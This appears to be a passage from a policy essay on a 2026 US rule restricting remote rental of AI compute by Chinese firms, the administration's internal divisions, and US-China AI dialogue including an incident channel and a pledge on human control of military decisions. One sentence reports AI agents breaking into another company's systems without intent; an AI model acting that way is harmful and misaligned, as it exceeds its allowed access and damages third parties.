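The government may have gone further than the law allows. The Bureau of Industry and Security used to advise that its rules did not cover companies that only provided computing capacity, because nothing was shipped to customers. WilmerHale notes that the Bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently assuming that it needed new powers to regulate such services. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law.

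The Bureau now also claims that some of these rentals have been illegal since 2023. The older rule banned exports "for an entity" with a Chinese headquarters, and the Bureau says this always covered a data centre where such a company had remote use of more than half the compute. The National Law Review was sarcastic about the claim, and Morrison Foerster calls the Bureau's statements about earlier deals contestable. The Bureau has told violators to report themselves, so the claim gives the government some power over operators even before a court rules on it.

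The administration was itself divided. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies seldom announce that other departments wrote their rules, and WilmerHale takes the wording as a sign of disagreement over whether to issue the rule.

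The timing also caused suspicion. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the rule came out days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. He had faced questions about Megaspeed, a customer that may have sent some of its Nvidia chips to China. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in Biden's National Security Council, said the controversy drove the new rule. The controversy may have affected when the rule came out, but officials are unlikely to have written its 132 pages in a few days.

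### Two accounts of the same talks

After a summit between Trump and Chinese president Xi Jinping, the US announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Axios reported that, according to the American side, both countries had agreed to that name. The Chinese statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", and Beijing said only that it valued Washington's use of the new term. The American name could easily mislead people into thinking that the two governments had agreed to discuss machines far more capable than humans.

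An incident channel is modest but useful. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, though no one at OpenAI intended it. If American agents did the same to a Chinese power company, Beijing would have to decide quickly whether it was under attack. A call from Washington could help if Beijing believed it. Neither government would learn much through the channel about the other's unreleased models. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's paper need that kind of information before they can trust each other to hold back.

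The September agreement called for another exchange by November, and the Shenzhen meeting just met that deadline. The talks also produced a statement on keeping humans involved in military decisions. Biden and Xi had set a precedent in November 2024, when they agreed that people and not AI should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both countries have an interest in such a promise, since neither wants the other's software to start a war by mistake. But checking which decisions a program is allowed to make is much harder than counting missiles, and the promise doesn't affect how fast anyone develops AI.

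The governments remain far from any agreement on the speed of AI development. Trump has rejected global rules for AI, and Beijing has rejected a slowdown. Beijing has reason to object, because the United States would keep its lead if both countries slowed down equally, and the chip rule suggests that Washington wants to extend that lead. Trump's position leaves no obvious way to carry out the last part of Amodei's plan, which was cooperation between countries.

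The two sides also disagree about whether the chip rule fits with the talks. The Commerce Department presents it as bringing remote access into line with existing controls on shipping chips. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, said the United States was "overstretching the concept of national security" and had violated understandings between the two countries. VOA reports that he also said China would take "necessary measures" but did not specify them.

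The next major meeting of leaders is the G20 summit in Miami, due on 14 and 15 December. Under the rule, US officials will approve or refuse licences for large rentals case by case, which will give Washington something to bargain with at the summit. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies need an answer on their applications by 17 February.
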